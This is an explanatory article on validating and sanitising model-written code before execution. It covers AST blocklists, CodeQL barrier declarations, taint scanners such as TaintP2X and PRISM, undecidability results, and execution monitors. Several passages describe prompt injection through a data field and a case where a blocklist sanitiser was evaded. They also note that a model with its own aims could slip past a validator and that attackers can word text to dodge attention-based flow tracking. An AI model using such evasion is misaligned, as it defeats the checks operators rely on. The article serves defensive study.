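# Sanitisers and validators for model-written code: what a check can establish before the code runs

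## What is a sanitiser for model-written code, and what would it mean to trust one?

A sanitiser for model-written code is a function that edits a language model's code to try to make it harmless. A validator accepts or rejects the code without changing it. Developers place these functions between the model and the interpreter (the software that executes the code) in applications that write programs on demand, such as data-analysis assistants and coding agents.

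Software security has long distinguished sanitisers from validators, though people often call both "sanitisers". The Application Security Verification Standard, a list of requirements from the security community OWASP, covers encoding and sanitisation in one chapter and validation in another, according to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) makes the same distinction for CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser (a tool that examines program text without running it and reports suspected weaknesses). In CodeQL, a sanitiser is a function whose output counts as clean for one named type of vulnerability, and a validator is a function that returns true or false about the data it receives.

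A faulty validator lets a bad program through or blocks a good one, whereas a faulty sanitiser can delete a line or rename a function and produce a program that neither the model nor the user wrote. That program may run without an error and give a wrong answer.

### From a request to a running program

Suppose an application answers questions about a company's sales data. A manager types "Which region grew fastest last quarter?" The application builds a prompt from the question, the column names and perhaps a few rows of the table, and sends it to a model. The model returns text, typically a sentence or two of explanation around a block of Python. The application extracts the block and passes it to a function named `validate_code`. If the function returns `True`, the Python interpreter runs the block with whatever access to files, network and database the application itself has, and the manager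 sees a chart.

A plain version of the function looks like this:

```python
import ast

FORBIDDEN = {"eval", "exec", "open"}

def validate_code(code):
    try:
        tree = ast.parse(code)
    except SyntaxError:
        return False
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            if any(item.name != "pandas" for item in node.names):
                return False
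        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            return False
        elif isinstance(node, ast.Name) and node.id in FORBIDDEN:
            return False
    return True
```

`ast.parse` turns the program text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree of the program's expressions and statements. The loop then visits every node. It returns `False` if it finds any import other than `import pandas` (pandas is the standard Python library for working with tables). It also returns `False` if it finds any use of the names `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code, or `open`, which opens files.

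Checking the tree avoids the false matches that a text search for "open" would produce, though the search would take only one line. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* gives the example of a search for the word "request", which also matches comments and functions with harmless names. In the sales application, a text search for "open" would reject every program that mentions a column named `open_orders`. The tree represents a column name in quotation marks as a string and the function `open` as a name, and it leaves out comments.

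The function accepts only the imports on an allowlist and rejects only the names on a blocklist. It therefore rejects any library that the developer never thought about, but accepts any built-in function that the developer overlooked.

Invariant Labs' *Code Validation* documents a real component very similar to the one in the example. It is part of a product for setting rules for AI agents (systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions). The component parses Python from a model's reply, exposes the syntax tree, and lists the imports, built-in functions and function calls it finds. The sample rule raises an error if `eval` is among the calls.

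A result of `True` can be trusted only if the interpreter runs the same text that the function checked. If the application trims the block or adds a few lines after the check, the result applies only to the earlier version.

### Where the untrusted data enters

Security engineers describe such a path using the terms source, sink and taint, which Semgrep, a company that makes a static analyser of the same name, defines in its glossary and its guide to writing rules. A source is where untrusted data enters a program. A sink is an operation that can do harm with that data. Taint is a mark that the analyser attaches to the data at the source and tracks through assignments and function calls, so that it can report any tainted value that reaches a sink. The analyser removes the mark when the data passes through a sanitiser or validator, even if the data is still unsafe.

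In the sales application, the sink is the call to the interpreter. The source is less obvious, because the usual example is something a user typed, and this code comes from a model the developer chose. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends that developers treat the model as they would any other user and validate its responses before passing them to backend functions. It reasons that anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so connecting the output to a function gives them indirect access to that function. Here that includes the manager and anyone whose words end up in the table, such as a customer who filled in a comments field.

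The vocabulary applies at two levels, which people mix up. The generated program is tainted data for the application, but it can also have sources and sinks of its own. In one of Invariant Labs' examples, a generated snippet reads a line from the keyboard and passes it to the operating system's command shell, and a rule runs Semgrep on the snippet to find dangerous patterns. Anyone who asks whether the code "handles untrusted input safely" needs to specify whether they mean the application's input or the generated program's.

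This sink is also harder to defend than the classic ones. The standard defences against injection keep untrusted text as data. An application escapes the text before putting it in a web page, so that the browser displays it instead of running it, or sends it to a database as a parameter of a fixed query. Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* recommends the same approach for model output. The model should supply only a few values, and the developer's own code should control how they are used. That is good advice for an application with a fixed menu of reports, but it eliminates the generated program, and the sales application has to run generated Python to produce the chart.

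### The official names for the failure

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), hosted by MITRE, is a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws. Its entry *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers products that invoke a generative AI component whose behaviour nobody can directly control, without adequately validating its outputs against the intended security, content or privacy policy. The entry lists the execution of unauthorised code or commands as the consequence.

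The definition depends on the word "intended". Validation is sufficient only relative to a policy, and the only policy `validate_code` has is its own list of rules. Someone would have to write down what the sales application must never do before anyone could tell whether the function falls under CWE-1426.

A working group wrote the CWE-1426 entry in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it quickly. MITRE discourages analysts from assigning it to real vulnerabilities because it may change and people often misread it. For output that goes straight into a component that parses and executes code, MITRE points to CWE-94, code injection, which fits the sales application better if `validate_code` is removed. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three public vulnerability records that cite CWE-1426 anyway, including a security bypass in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code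 from November 2025.

The mitigations are perhaps the most useful part of the entry. MITRE's first is to run the output in an untrusted or unprivileged space, because the output can't be trusted. Further down, it lists external components that monitor the output. MITRE also warns that developers may rely on input filtering and the model's training because they overestimate how well these work.

OWASP's list of the top ten risks in applications built on language models covers similar ground under "improper output handling", which it defines as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before other components receive it. In its first example, output goes directly into a system shell or a function such as `exec` or `eval`. This results in remote code execution, where an outsider can run code on the server. OWASP adds that the impact is greater when the model has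 more privileges than the end user should have.

Improper output handling fell from fifth place in the 2025 edition to tenth and last, as LLM10:2026, in the edition published on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Invicti, a security vendor, notes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry's scope has nevertheless grown to include terminals that obey control sequences in the output and display software that automatically fetches whatever the output links to. Invicti reads the lower rank as a sign that other risks became more urgent. That may well be right, but the ranking is weak evidence either way, because three quarters of its weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The rank also does not measure how often a function like `validate_code` lets something through.

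### Three causes and two meanings of "unsafe"

Generated code can be unsafe because the model made a mistake. For example, a model asked to tidy the sales table might overwrite the only copy with its cleaned version. OWASP's examples of such mistakes include generated code with injection flaws and code that relies on packages the model invented. An attacker can register those package names and publish malware under them.

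Model-written code can be unsafe because an attacker steered the model. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In an example from OWASP, a tool summarises a web page containing a hidden instruction, which leads the model to collect sensitive content and send it to the attacker's server. In the sales application, an attacker could put such an instruction in the comments field, and the manager who typed the question would not know it was there.

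The model itself may also pursue something its user did not ask for, with no attacker involved. OWASP's separate list for AI agents has an entry for "rogue agents", which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises as compromised or malicious agents that deviate from their intended goals. The entry covers both causes, since "compromised" implies an attacker. They are still worth separating, because protecting the prompt from outsiders does not stop a model from deviating on its own.

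The word "unsafe" also has two meanings, and either can apply whatever the cause. Code may do harm when it runs, for example by deleting the sales table or sending it somewhere. Or it may contain a weakness that someone can exploit later. For example, code that produces the right chart today may build a database query by pasting in a customer's name, which lets an attacker sign up as a customer under a name that changes what the query does. A program that wipes the sales table need not have a weakness of this kind, and a program with a serious weakness can run a thousand times without doing damage. Invariant Labs' list of risks includes both code that contains vulnerabilities and code that escapes its execution environment, along with code that crashes or is hard to maintain.

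Most measurements cover only one meaning, so it helps to check what the researchers counted. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares the flags of static analysers with three sets of test programs. In BaxBench a working program counts as insecure if an exploit against it succeeded, in SecEvalPlus if it fails a security test, and in RiskyPy if a language model acting as judge calls it insecure. The BaxBench figure measures weaknesses and doesn't estimate how many programs would damage the machine that first runs them.

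*Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) gets closer to observing behaviour. Its pipeline scans programs with two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, has a language model reason about possible weaknesses, and then tries to generate working exploits in isolated environments, to measure how much of the code the scanners don't flag is still exploitable. This gives stronger evidence than a scan, which never runs the code. But both are evidence about whether an attacker could exploit the program, and a program could resist every attempted exploit and still overwrite its owner's files as soon as it starts.

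Evidence and defences that apply to one meaning therefore do not automatically apply to the other. A sandbox, which limits what running code can reach, can contain the damage from a first run. But if the manager then asks a colleague to put the script on the company website, it will still have the weakness and will no longer be running in the sandbox.

### What `True` means, and to whom

`True` from `validate_code` means only that the text parses as Python, has no imports other than pandas, and never uses the names `eval`, `exec` or `open`. These are properties of how the code is written, but people want to know about its semantic properties, which concern what the program does when it runs.

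A check is sound for a policy if it never accepts a program that violates the policy. If *A* is the set of programs that the check accepts and *S* is the set that satisfies the policy, soundness means *A* ⊆ *S*. A sound check may still reject good programs. A function that always returns `False` is sound for every policy, but it is useless because it rejects every program. It makes little sense to call a validator sound without naming the policy. `validate_code` is sound, almost trivially, for the policy "no imports except pandas, and none of these three names", but not for the policy "running this program changes no files", because pandas itself has functions that write files.

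Where soundness is out of reach, people measure. Recall is the share of unsafe programs that a check flags, and precision is the share of flagged programs that are unsafe. Suppose that the model writes 1,000 programs, that 50 of them are unsafe, and that a validator rejects 40, of which 30 are unsafe. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{30}{50} = 60\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{30}{40} = 75\%.$$

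For someone who sees a `True`, the more useful number is the share of accepted programs that are unsafe. Here it is 20 out of 960, or about 2%. This is low mostly because unsafe programs were rare to begin with; without a validator, the share would have been 5%.

These numbers also depend on where the programs came from, so the three causes matter for a check. Honest mistakes occur regardless of what the validator contains, but an attacker can try different wordings until one gets through. 60% recall on honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a validator will protect against injected instructions. A model with an aim of its own might also find a way through if it had seen the validator's code or its past rejections. Soundness covers every program that anyone could submit, so even 100% recall on a test set does not establish it.

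Three people rely on the `True` that `validate_code` returns, and none of them can get what they need from the function's rules alone. The developer who wrote the line that runs the code on `True` needs the program to do no harm with the application's privileges. The manager takes the chart as an answer to the question, but `validate_code` receives only the code, so it can't check whether the program answers that question. A program that counts refunds as sales passes. The University of Wisconsin's course text *Static Analysis Tools* makes the same point about static analysers generally: they have no information about what a program is intended to do. The colleague who puts the script on the website needs it to withstand input that nobody has sent yet.

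## What does a security scanner assume when it sees a validation function?

A taint-tracking scanner reads the source code of the sales application itself, before any model has written a program for it. The relevant part comes down to four lines:

```python
reply = ask_model(question, columns, rows)
code = extract_block(reply)
if validate_code(code):
    exec(code)
```

If the developer has told the scanner that `ask_model` returns untrusted data, the scanner marks `reply` as tainted. On the second line, `extract_block` builds its result from `reply`, so the mark passes to `code`. The extracted text differs from the reply, but whoever controls the reply still controls it. GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for Python* labels such functions "taint". On the third line, `validate_code` returns `True` or `False` but doesn't change `code`, which stays tainted. On the fourth line, `code` becomes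 the first argument of `exec`, which the guide lists as a sink for code injection, so the scanner reports a path from the model to the interpreter.

The warning is accurate, because the application does run model-written text. But the developer has already written a validator, `validate_code`, and will want the warning to go away. The usual way to remove it is to declare the validator to the scanner.

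### What a declaration contains

CodeQL calls a sanitiser a barrier and a validator a barrier guard. A barrier guard stops taint only on the branch of a condition that runs when the function has accepted the data. Developers used to need custom code in CodeQL's query language to define either. Since April 2026, with version 2.25.2, they can add a row to a YAML settings file instead, as GitHub announced.

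The example in GitHub's *Customizing library models for C and C++* declares a validator called `is_safe`:

```yaml
- ["", "", False, "is_safe", "", "", "Argument[*0]", "true", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

The row gives the function's name, the argument it checks, the return value that counts as acceptance, a kind of vulnerability, and the row's origin (here, a person wrote it). A declaration for `validate_code` would need the same information, with `code-injection` as the kind. With that declaration in place, the scanner stops tracking taint at the `if` and no longer reports the warning.

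No column describes what the function does. The guide gives no body for `is_safe` and describes no step in which CodeQL examines one. The developer could replace the body of `validate_code` with `return True`, and the declaration would still match and suppress the warning. The reference page for the Python version, GitHub's *Module ExternalBarrierGuard*, likewise defines the guard as one that validates data "as described by an external predicate", which here means the developer's declaration.

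CodeQL does check where `exec` is called relative to the validation. If the application calls `exec` on the branch where `validate_code` returned `False`, or before the check, the barrier doesn't apply and CodeQL still reports the path. This catches code that calls a validator but ignores its result.

Some CodeQL queries also look for known mistakes in validators. GitHub's *Incomplete URL substring sanitization* flags code that accepts a URL if the name of an allowed site appears anywhere in it. An attacker can get past such a check by putting that name in a part of the URL that doesn't determine where it leads. But someone had to know about this mistake to write the query, and the query doesn't detect a blocklist that omits a dangerous function.

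Trusting the declaration is a reasonable design for a scanner. Without barriers, the scanner would warn at every use of a correct escaping function, and developers would soon stop reading the warnings. But the results don't show when a declaration is mistaken. Developers can also publish declarations in shared packs, and CodeQL combines the rows from every file it loads, so a bad row in a downloaded pack can suppress warnings in a project whose developers never saw that row.

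### Safe for what?

GitHub's example of a sanitiser is `mysql_real_escape_string`, which escapes special characters in text bound for a database query. Its declaration has the kind `sql-injection`. The barrier covers only that kind, so it has no effect if the application sends the escaped text to a command shell. The Python guide lists separate kinds of sink for code, shell commands, file paths, database queries and HTML, among others.

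The kinds of sanitiser are separate because each destination gives meaning to different characters. HTML escaping replaces characters such as angle brackets and quotation marks. The Python line `table.clear()` contains none of them, so an HTML sanitiser leaves it unchanged and an interpreter would run it.

Even the right kind is poorly suited to generated code. In most applications, a `code-injection` barrier means that untrusted data can no longer act as code. That is false for every program `validate_code` accepts, because it accepts text so that it can run as code. The developer means that accepted programs are harmless, but the guide lists no kind for that.

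### Scanners that start from the model's reply

So far the developer has declared `ask_model` to be a source. Without that declaration, the scanner may give no warning for a validator to silence. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, report that CodeQL and Semgrep treat the return value of a model call as opaque and never mark it as a source. If so, an application could pass a reply straight to `exec` with no validator and still get a clean scan.

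*TaintP2X*, which He, Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026, describes a scanner designed to fill this gap. The scanner is built on Pysa, an open-source static analyser for Python, and lists 97 interfaces for calling a model, 49 from model providers and 48 from libraries that wrap them. Developers often write their own wrappers, like `ask_model`, so the scanner finds the listed calls in the syntax tree, extracts the surrounding function or class, and uses a language model to judge whether it acts as a source. It then follows taint forwards from the sources and backwards from 236 sink functions, which run code or commands, touch files, query databases or make network requests, and keeps the paths that meet.

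In a test on 35 known vulnerabilities in applications and libraries that use language models, TaintP2X found 27, a recall of 77.1%. It found 18 of the 22 code injection flaws, but only 4 of the 7 that involved database queries. Of two earlier tools, LLMSmith found 17 vulnerabilities and AgentFuzz found 7. The comparison somewhat overstates TaintP2X's advantage, because many of the other tools' misses are cases they could not analyse at all. AgentFuzz, for instance, has to run an application to test it, and it produced no result for most of the code injection cases.

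A larger survey started with 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a model call and a sensitive sink, and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 of them. Of those paths, 74 involved running code or commands, and 50 of the 74 ended in `exec` or `eval`.

The rate of 75 in 4,772 reflects only what one tool, Pysa, reported, so the true rate could be higher. Pysa has trouble following data through dynamic imports and code generated at run time, which the paper describes as common in applications of this type. The star threshold also excluded most of the repositories the team had collected.

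### Asking a model whether the sanitiser works

TaintP2X examines the code of a possible sanitiser, which a CodeQL declaration does not do. For each suspicious path, it splits the call chain into functions and prompts a language model about them over several turns. The prompts include known exploit patterns, evasion techniques and common causes of false alarms, and the model can search the rest of the code for context. The model then judges whether the source is genuine, whether any sanitiser on the path neutralises the taint, and whether the whole path is exploitable. The aim is to separate functions that really sanitise from those that only resemble sanitisers in name or structure.

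One vulnerability the researchers examined is in AnyNode, a component of the visual workflow tool ComfyUI. AnyNode asks a model to write Python and runs it on the host machine. Before the call to `exec`, a function named `sanitize_code` parses the code into a syntax tree and checks it with a class named `CodeSanitizer`, which holds a list of forbidden names. The function closely resembles `validate_code`. The researchers got the model to write a script that used nothing on the list and still created a file on the host. Declaring `sanitize_code` as a sanitiser in CodeQL would have hidden this path.

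The team ran the scanner with different parts switched on to measure what the model's judgement adds. The labels "real" and "false" for the flagged paths are the paper's own.

| Configuration | Flagged | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking with listed sources | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36.2% |
| The same, with the model's validation | 111 | 69 | 42 | 62.2% |
| Taint tracking with sources found by the model added | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36.1% |
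| The same, with the model's validation | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64.4% |
| All parts, including a check that users can influence the prompt | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68.4% |

Adding the model's validation to the basic scanner raises precision from 36.2% to 62.2%, so a much smaller share of the warnings someone has to read are false. The same step also judges sources and exploitability, and the paper does not give separate results, so the gain doesn't measure how well the model recognises a working sanitiser.

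The number of real paths also falls, from 79 to 69. The model seems to have dismissed 10 real vulnerabilities along with 97 false alarms, yet the paper lists no false negatives for this configuration. In the complete system, the number of real paths falls from 95 to 78, a loss of 17, but the paper lists only 4 false negatives. Perhaps the team classified some paths differently between runs. If not, the validation step in the first configuration silently discards about one real vulnerability in eight, as a mistaken barrier does.

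Other results in the paper are more favourable. Three security experts audited 100 sampled paths, and their verdicts agreed closely with the model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Swapping in other models left at least 91% of the validation verdicts the same, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with experts because a deceptive function name could mislead every model. There were also errors in the opposite direction, as some of the remaining false alarms were paths that a working check or allowlist blocked at run time.

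Developers have confirmed few of the 101 findings. The team submitted 40 issues, of which maintainers confirmed 7 and fixed 5. The team held back others because an advisory already existed, the impact was low, or the code was only a test or demonstration. An unanswered report may still be correct, since maintainers of small projects often don't reply, but only the 7 confirmed issues have support from outside the research team.

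### Does the attacker's text survive the model?

TaintP2X covers the route from a model's reply to a sink. It handles the route into the reply more crudely. It drops a path if the prompt is fixed text and otherwise assumes that users can influence the output. In the sales application, an attacker who wrote a customer comment controls only the prompt's slot for table rows. Whether this control matters depends on what the model does with the comment, which no source code describes.

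Xu, Cheng and colleagues built a model of this step called PRISM. They collected 8,119 pairs from open-source Python applications, each made up of a value in a prompt slot and the language model's output, and sorted them with 25 labels. A value might appear word for word in the output, be paraphrased or summarised, be reduced to a yes or no, or leave no trace. Four labels count as blocking: the model ignored the value, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. At least some of the value's content reached the output in 93% of pairs.

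The labels give a rule for taint. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the values in the slots,

$$\text{output is tainted} \iff \text{some } p_i \text{ is tainted and reaches the output.}$$

Xu and colleagues tested the rule on 353 combinations of a slot and a dangerous sink. Human reviewers found that in 110 of them, an attacker who controlled the slot could get content through to the sink. Treating every slot as dangerous finds all 110, but with a precision of only 31.2%. PRISM, with a language model tracing the rest of the path through the application's code, reached 72.5% precision and 93.6% recall.

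The results are most worrying for applications that run generated code. When a value shaped a code snippet in the output, it could reach the sink in 52 of 61 cases (85.2%), compared with 7 of 8 for shell commands and 0 of 11 for summaries. A model that turns a question into Python is therefore a poor filter, and a scanner that treats everything the sales application's model writes as tainted would rarely be wrong.

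PRISM's "ignored" label also deserves some caution. Reviewers judged that 4 of the 30 combinations with this label could still reach the sink. The labels describe what a model did with one plausible value, which another model had inferred from the surrounding code. An attacker can choose a different value. For example, a model may ignore a comment that praises the delivery service but follow one that contains an instruction.

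*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later tool from an overlapping team, avoids part of this problem by examining each actual call. Scanners otherwise have two crude choices at a model call. They can cut every flow, which misses all attacks, or taint the output with every input, which spreads warnings to data the model never used. Across call sites from 2,103 groups of related repositories, 12–14% of the values did not reach the output. Sightline measures the model's attention to each value while it produces its reply (attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text). A classifier trained on labelled examples then predicts which values the output used.

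The team set the tool's threshold to miss about 1% of true flows. At that setting, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of spurious flows, depending on the model, and took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. The 1% is an average, and it is mathematically guaranteed only if new calls come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. An attacker can break that condition by wording a comment so that the model follows it while giving it little attention. The paper proves that text given little attention can, in principle, still determine the output, although none of the 11,746 true flows measured on one of the models came close to this case.

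## Can any check decide what a program will do before it runs?

Using a scanner or a language model to implement `validate_code` does not settle whether any version could always be right. Suppose the sales application's policy is that generated programs never delete a file. An ideal validator would accept exactly the programs that satisfy this policy. No such validator can exist for a language like Python, at least if programs may use unlimited time and memory.

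No check can decide this for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. Under the theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns a program's behaviour, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is undecidable if no algorithm can determine, correctly and in finite time for every program, whether the program has it.

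Rice's theorem concerns the results programs return. A program can delete a file without ever returning a result, so *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. The proof is nearly the same.

### A perfect deletion checker would solve the halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every program. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program G that takes a program's text and uses `halts` to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If the program would stop, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops. Given its own text, G stops exactly when `halts` reports that it doesn't, so `halts` is wrong about G.

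Now suppose someone has a perfect deletion checker, `deletes_a_file`. For any program P and input x, we can build a program Q that runs P on x and then deletes a file. Q runs P in an interpreter, called `simulate` in the sketch below, that keeps P's file operations away from the real disk. Q therefore deletes a real file exactly when P halts on x, even if P contains deletions of its own.

```python
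def halts(p, x):
    q = f"simulate({p!r}, {x!r})\ndelete_file('sales.csv')"
    return deletes_a_file(q)
```

The function writes the text of `q` and passes it to the checker without running `q`, so the function finishes whenever the checker does. It would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so `deletes_a_file` can't exist.

The argument also works if the last line of `q` sends a message or changes a password instead of deleting something. It applies to any property of behaviour that some program has and a program that does nothing lacks. If the program that does nothing has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property.

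Running a program can show that it deletes a file but not that it never will, because a program that has deleted nothing so far may still do so at the next step. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. There is no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test run of practical length.

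### What the theorem leaves possible

Syntactic properties remain decidable. `validate_code` determines without error whether a program imports anything except pandas, because the answer is in the text. Amer and colleagues point out that a check for a fixed list of banned phrases needs only one pass over the text.

A validator can also be sound for a semantic policy if it rejects every program it can't prove safe. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a check for the policy "eventually terminates" that accepts only programs that terminate within 100 steps. Every accepted program complies, but the check rejects a harmless program that needs 101 steps. Practical sound verifiers also reject some compliant programs to ensure that every program they accept complies.

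This trade-off never produces a perfect check. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any possible text, every sound check for an undecidable policy rejects infinitely many good programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program runs the checker on its own code and performs the forbidden action only if the checker accepts it. A sound checker can't accept this program, so the program never performs the action, and the checker has failed to accept a safe program. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. However, someone who asks for a sales chart doesn't need such a program, and knowing that infinitely many good programs are rejected doesn't help a developer work out how many of them are useful.

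Exact checks are possible for restricted languages. If every program in a language stops within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a checker can run any program to the end and see what it does. A small language for filtering and adding up table columns could have this property. Amer and colleagues warn that restricting the format of programs doesn't help unless it also limits what they can compute. `validate_code` restricts imports and three names, but it allows loops and integers of any size, which are enough to express any computation.

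The remaining option is to limit the question to a fixed number of steps. "Deletes no file in its first million steps" is decidable, because a checker can run the program for a million steps. But if the program reads input, the checker has to consider every input the program could receive. Hamlen and colleagues describe such a check for "terminates within 100 steps", which simulates the program on every input 100 symbols long. With only two possible symbols, that takes about 10³⁰ simulations.

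### Real computers are finite

The proof of undecidability assumes unlimited time and memory. No real computer has either, so an engineer might object that the result is irrelevant. A program with *m* bits of memory, including its position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input and has deleted nothing after 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it is in a loop and will never delete anything. A checker can therefore find the right answer by simulating at most 2ᵐ steps.

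The reply is that the wait can be impossibly long and that no cleverer method avoids it in every case. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite. Let *D* be a checker that always determines correctly whether a program performs a forbidden action within *T* steps. The program *d_T* runs *D* on its own code, performs the forbidden action if *D* accepts it, and does nothing if *D* rejects it. If *D* finishes early enough for *d_T* to act within its *T* steps, the verdict is wrong either way. An always-correct checker must therefore be slow on this program. On a standard model of a computer,

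$$\text{time}(D \text{ on } d_T) \;\geq\; \frac{T}{c} - O(\log T),$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the checker. The program *d_T* is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

Setting *T* to 2ᵐ gives the result for a finite machine. For programs with 100 bits (about 12 bytes) of memory, 2ᵐ is roughly 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The constant *c* makes little difference at that scale. Pérez-Acle also shows that the checker needs more memory than the programs it checks, apart from a fixed allowance.

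In practice, the sales application would stop any program after, say, 30 seconds, so the developer can find out what a program does by running it in a sandbox for that long. By Pérez-Acle's result, any check that beats the sandbox by more than a constant factor in the worst case must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. But a trial run settles the question only if the real run has the same inputs. A program that reads the date, for example, could run harmlessly in the sandbox today and delete the table tomorrow.

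Another version of the objection is that a model's replies have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them. Amer and colleagues agree that an exact validator is therefore possible in principle, since a long enough table could list the right verdict for every reply. But they prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the exact validator for every length limit it is given.

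### Does the theorem explain why validators fail?

Rice's theorem rules out a validator that accepts every good program and rejects every bad one, but it allows a sound validator, which rejects every bad program and may also reject some good ones. Deployed validators typically fail by accepting a program that a sound check would have rejected, as AnyNode's `sanitize_code` did. That error was avoidable and came from the developers' choice to rely on a blocklist.

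The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, as Amer and colleagues show. For any probability distribution over a model's outputs, some finite set contains all but a tiny share of what the model will produce. A validator that accepts the good programs in that set and rejects everything else is sound and rarely rejects a good program. This does not provide a way to build the validator, because someone would still have to work out which programs in the set are good. But it does mean that undecidability alone cannot explain a particular failure rate. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs and seldom affects typical ones.

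Whether a program terminates is often easy to judge in practice, even though termination was the original undecidable property. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98 for programs that terminate and 0.97 for those that may not. When the team counted only answers on which ten samples agreed, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 trailed only the competition's winning tool.

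The models were much worse at supporting their answers. For each program that might run forever, they had to describe an infinite path through it in a form that a separate tool could check. GPT-5 gave a valid description for only 41.4% of the programs it correctly judged might run forever. A correct verdict is still useful without one, but anyone who relies on it has to trust the model.

High accuracy on such a benchmark is also weak evidence of safety against an attacker, who can choose the program. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the loss. If an attacker sends a share α of requests, gets a harmful program past the validator with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per request is at least ασλ, however rarely the validator errs on ordinary requests. The bound also applies to decidable policies, so a badly written syntactic check has the same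 weakness.

### What a monitor can stop

An execution monitor watches a running program and stops it before it takes a forbidden action. Under the deletion policy, it stops the program when the next action would delete a file. This avoids the halting problem because the monitor only needs to identify the next action, while a validator has to predict the entire run. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no mistakes if it observes every action and can stop each one, even though no validator can enforce the same policy exactly.

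Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies monitors of this kind can enforce. A monitor must judge each run separately, using only the steps so far, because it has no information about the program's future or about what the program would have done with other inputs. If it stops a run, the steps up to that point must already violate the policy, whatever might have followed. If a run violates the policy, the violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps.

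Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. Informally, they require that something bad never happens. Let σ be a run, let *P̂*(σ) mean that the run is acceptable, and let σ[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. Then *P̂* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

$$\neg \hat{P}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \neg \hat{P}(\sigma[..i]\,\tau),$$

where τ is any continuation. Every unacceptable run has a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable.

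One of Schneider's examples is the policy that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in one that allows everything and moves to the other when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. In the sales application, this would prevent a program from reading a file of customer records and then emailing them to an attacker.

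"Eventually responds" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because any finite run can still go on to satisfy it. If the manager has no chart yet, the chart could still appear at the next step, so there is never a moment when the run has definitely violated the policy. Adding a deadline of 30 seconds turns it into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because it can stop the program but can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a policy that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. If the deadline counts the program's own steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program before the limit, but the manager still doesn't get a chart.

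"Leaks no secret" falls outside for a different reason. Suppose a program reads a confidential salary and prints the number 7. Whether it has leaked anything depends on what it would have printed if the salary had been different, which a single run doesn't show, so the policy is a condition on the whole set of possible runs. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading a file, but this also stops programs that would have sent something harmless.

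Comparing two runs doesn't solve the problem either. If a program prints 7 for one salary and nothing for another, the second run may just be slow and print 7 later. Pérez-Acle proves that, with no time limit, no procedure can confirm every program that leaks in this sense, and none can confirm every program that doesn't.

Schneider's positive results also require that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message. Schneider notes that some of these may be buried deep in the system. Omitting one has the same effect as leaving a name off a blocklist, so the protection a deployed monitor gives depends on how complete its list of actions is. Monitoring is also difficult when the harm lies in text that the program writes. If the program saves a script for a colleague to run later, judging the script before it is saved means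 deciding what it will do without running it, which is the validator's original problem.

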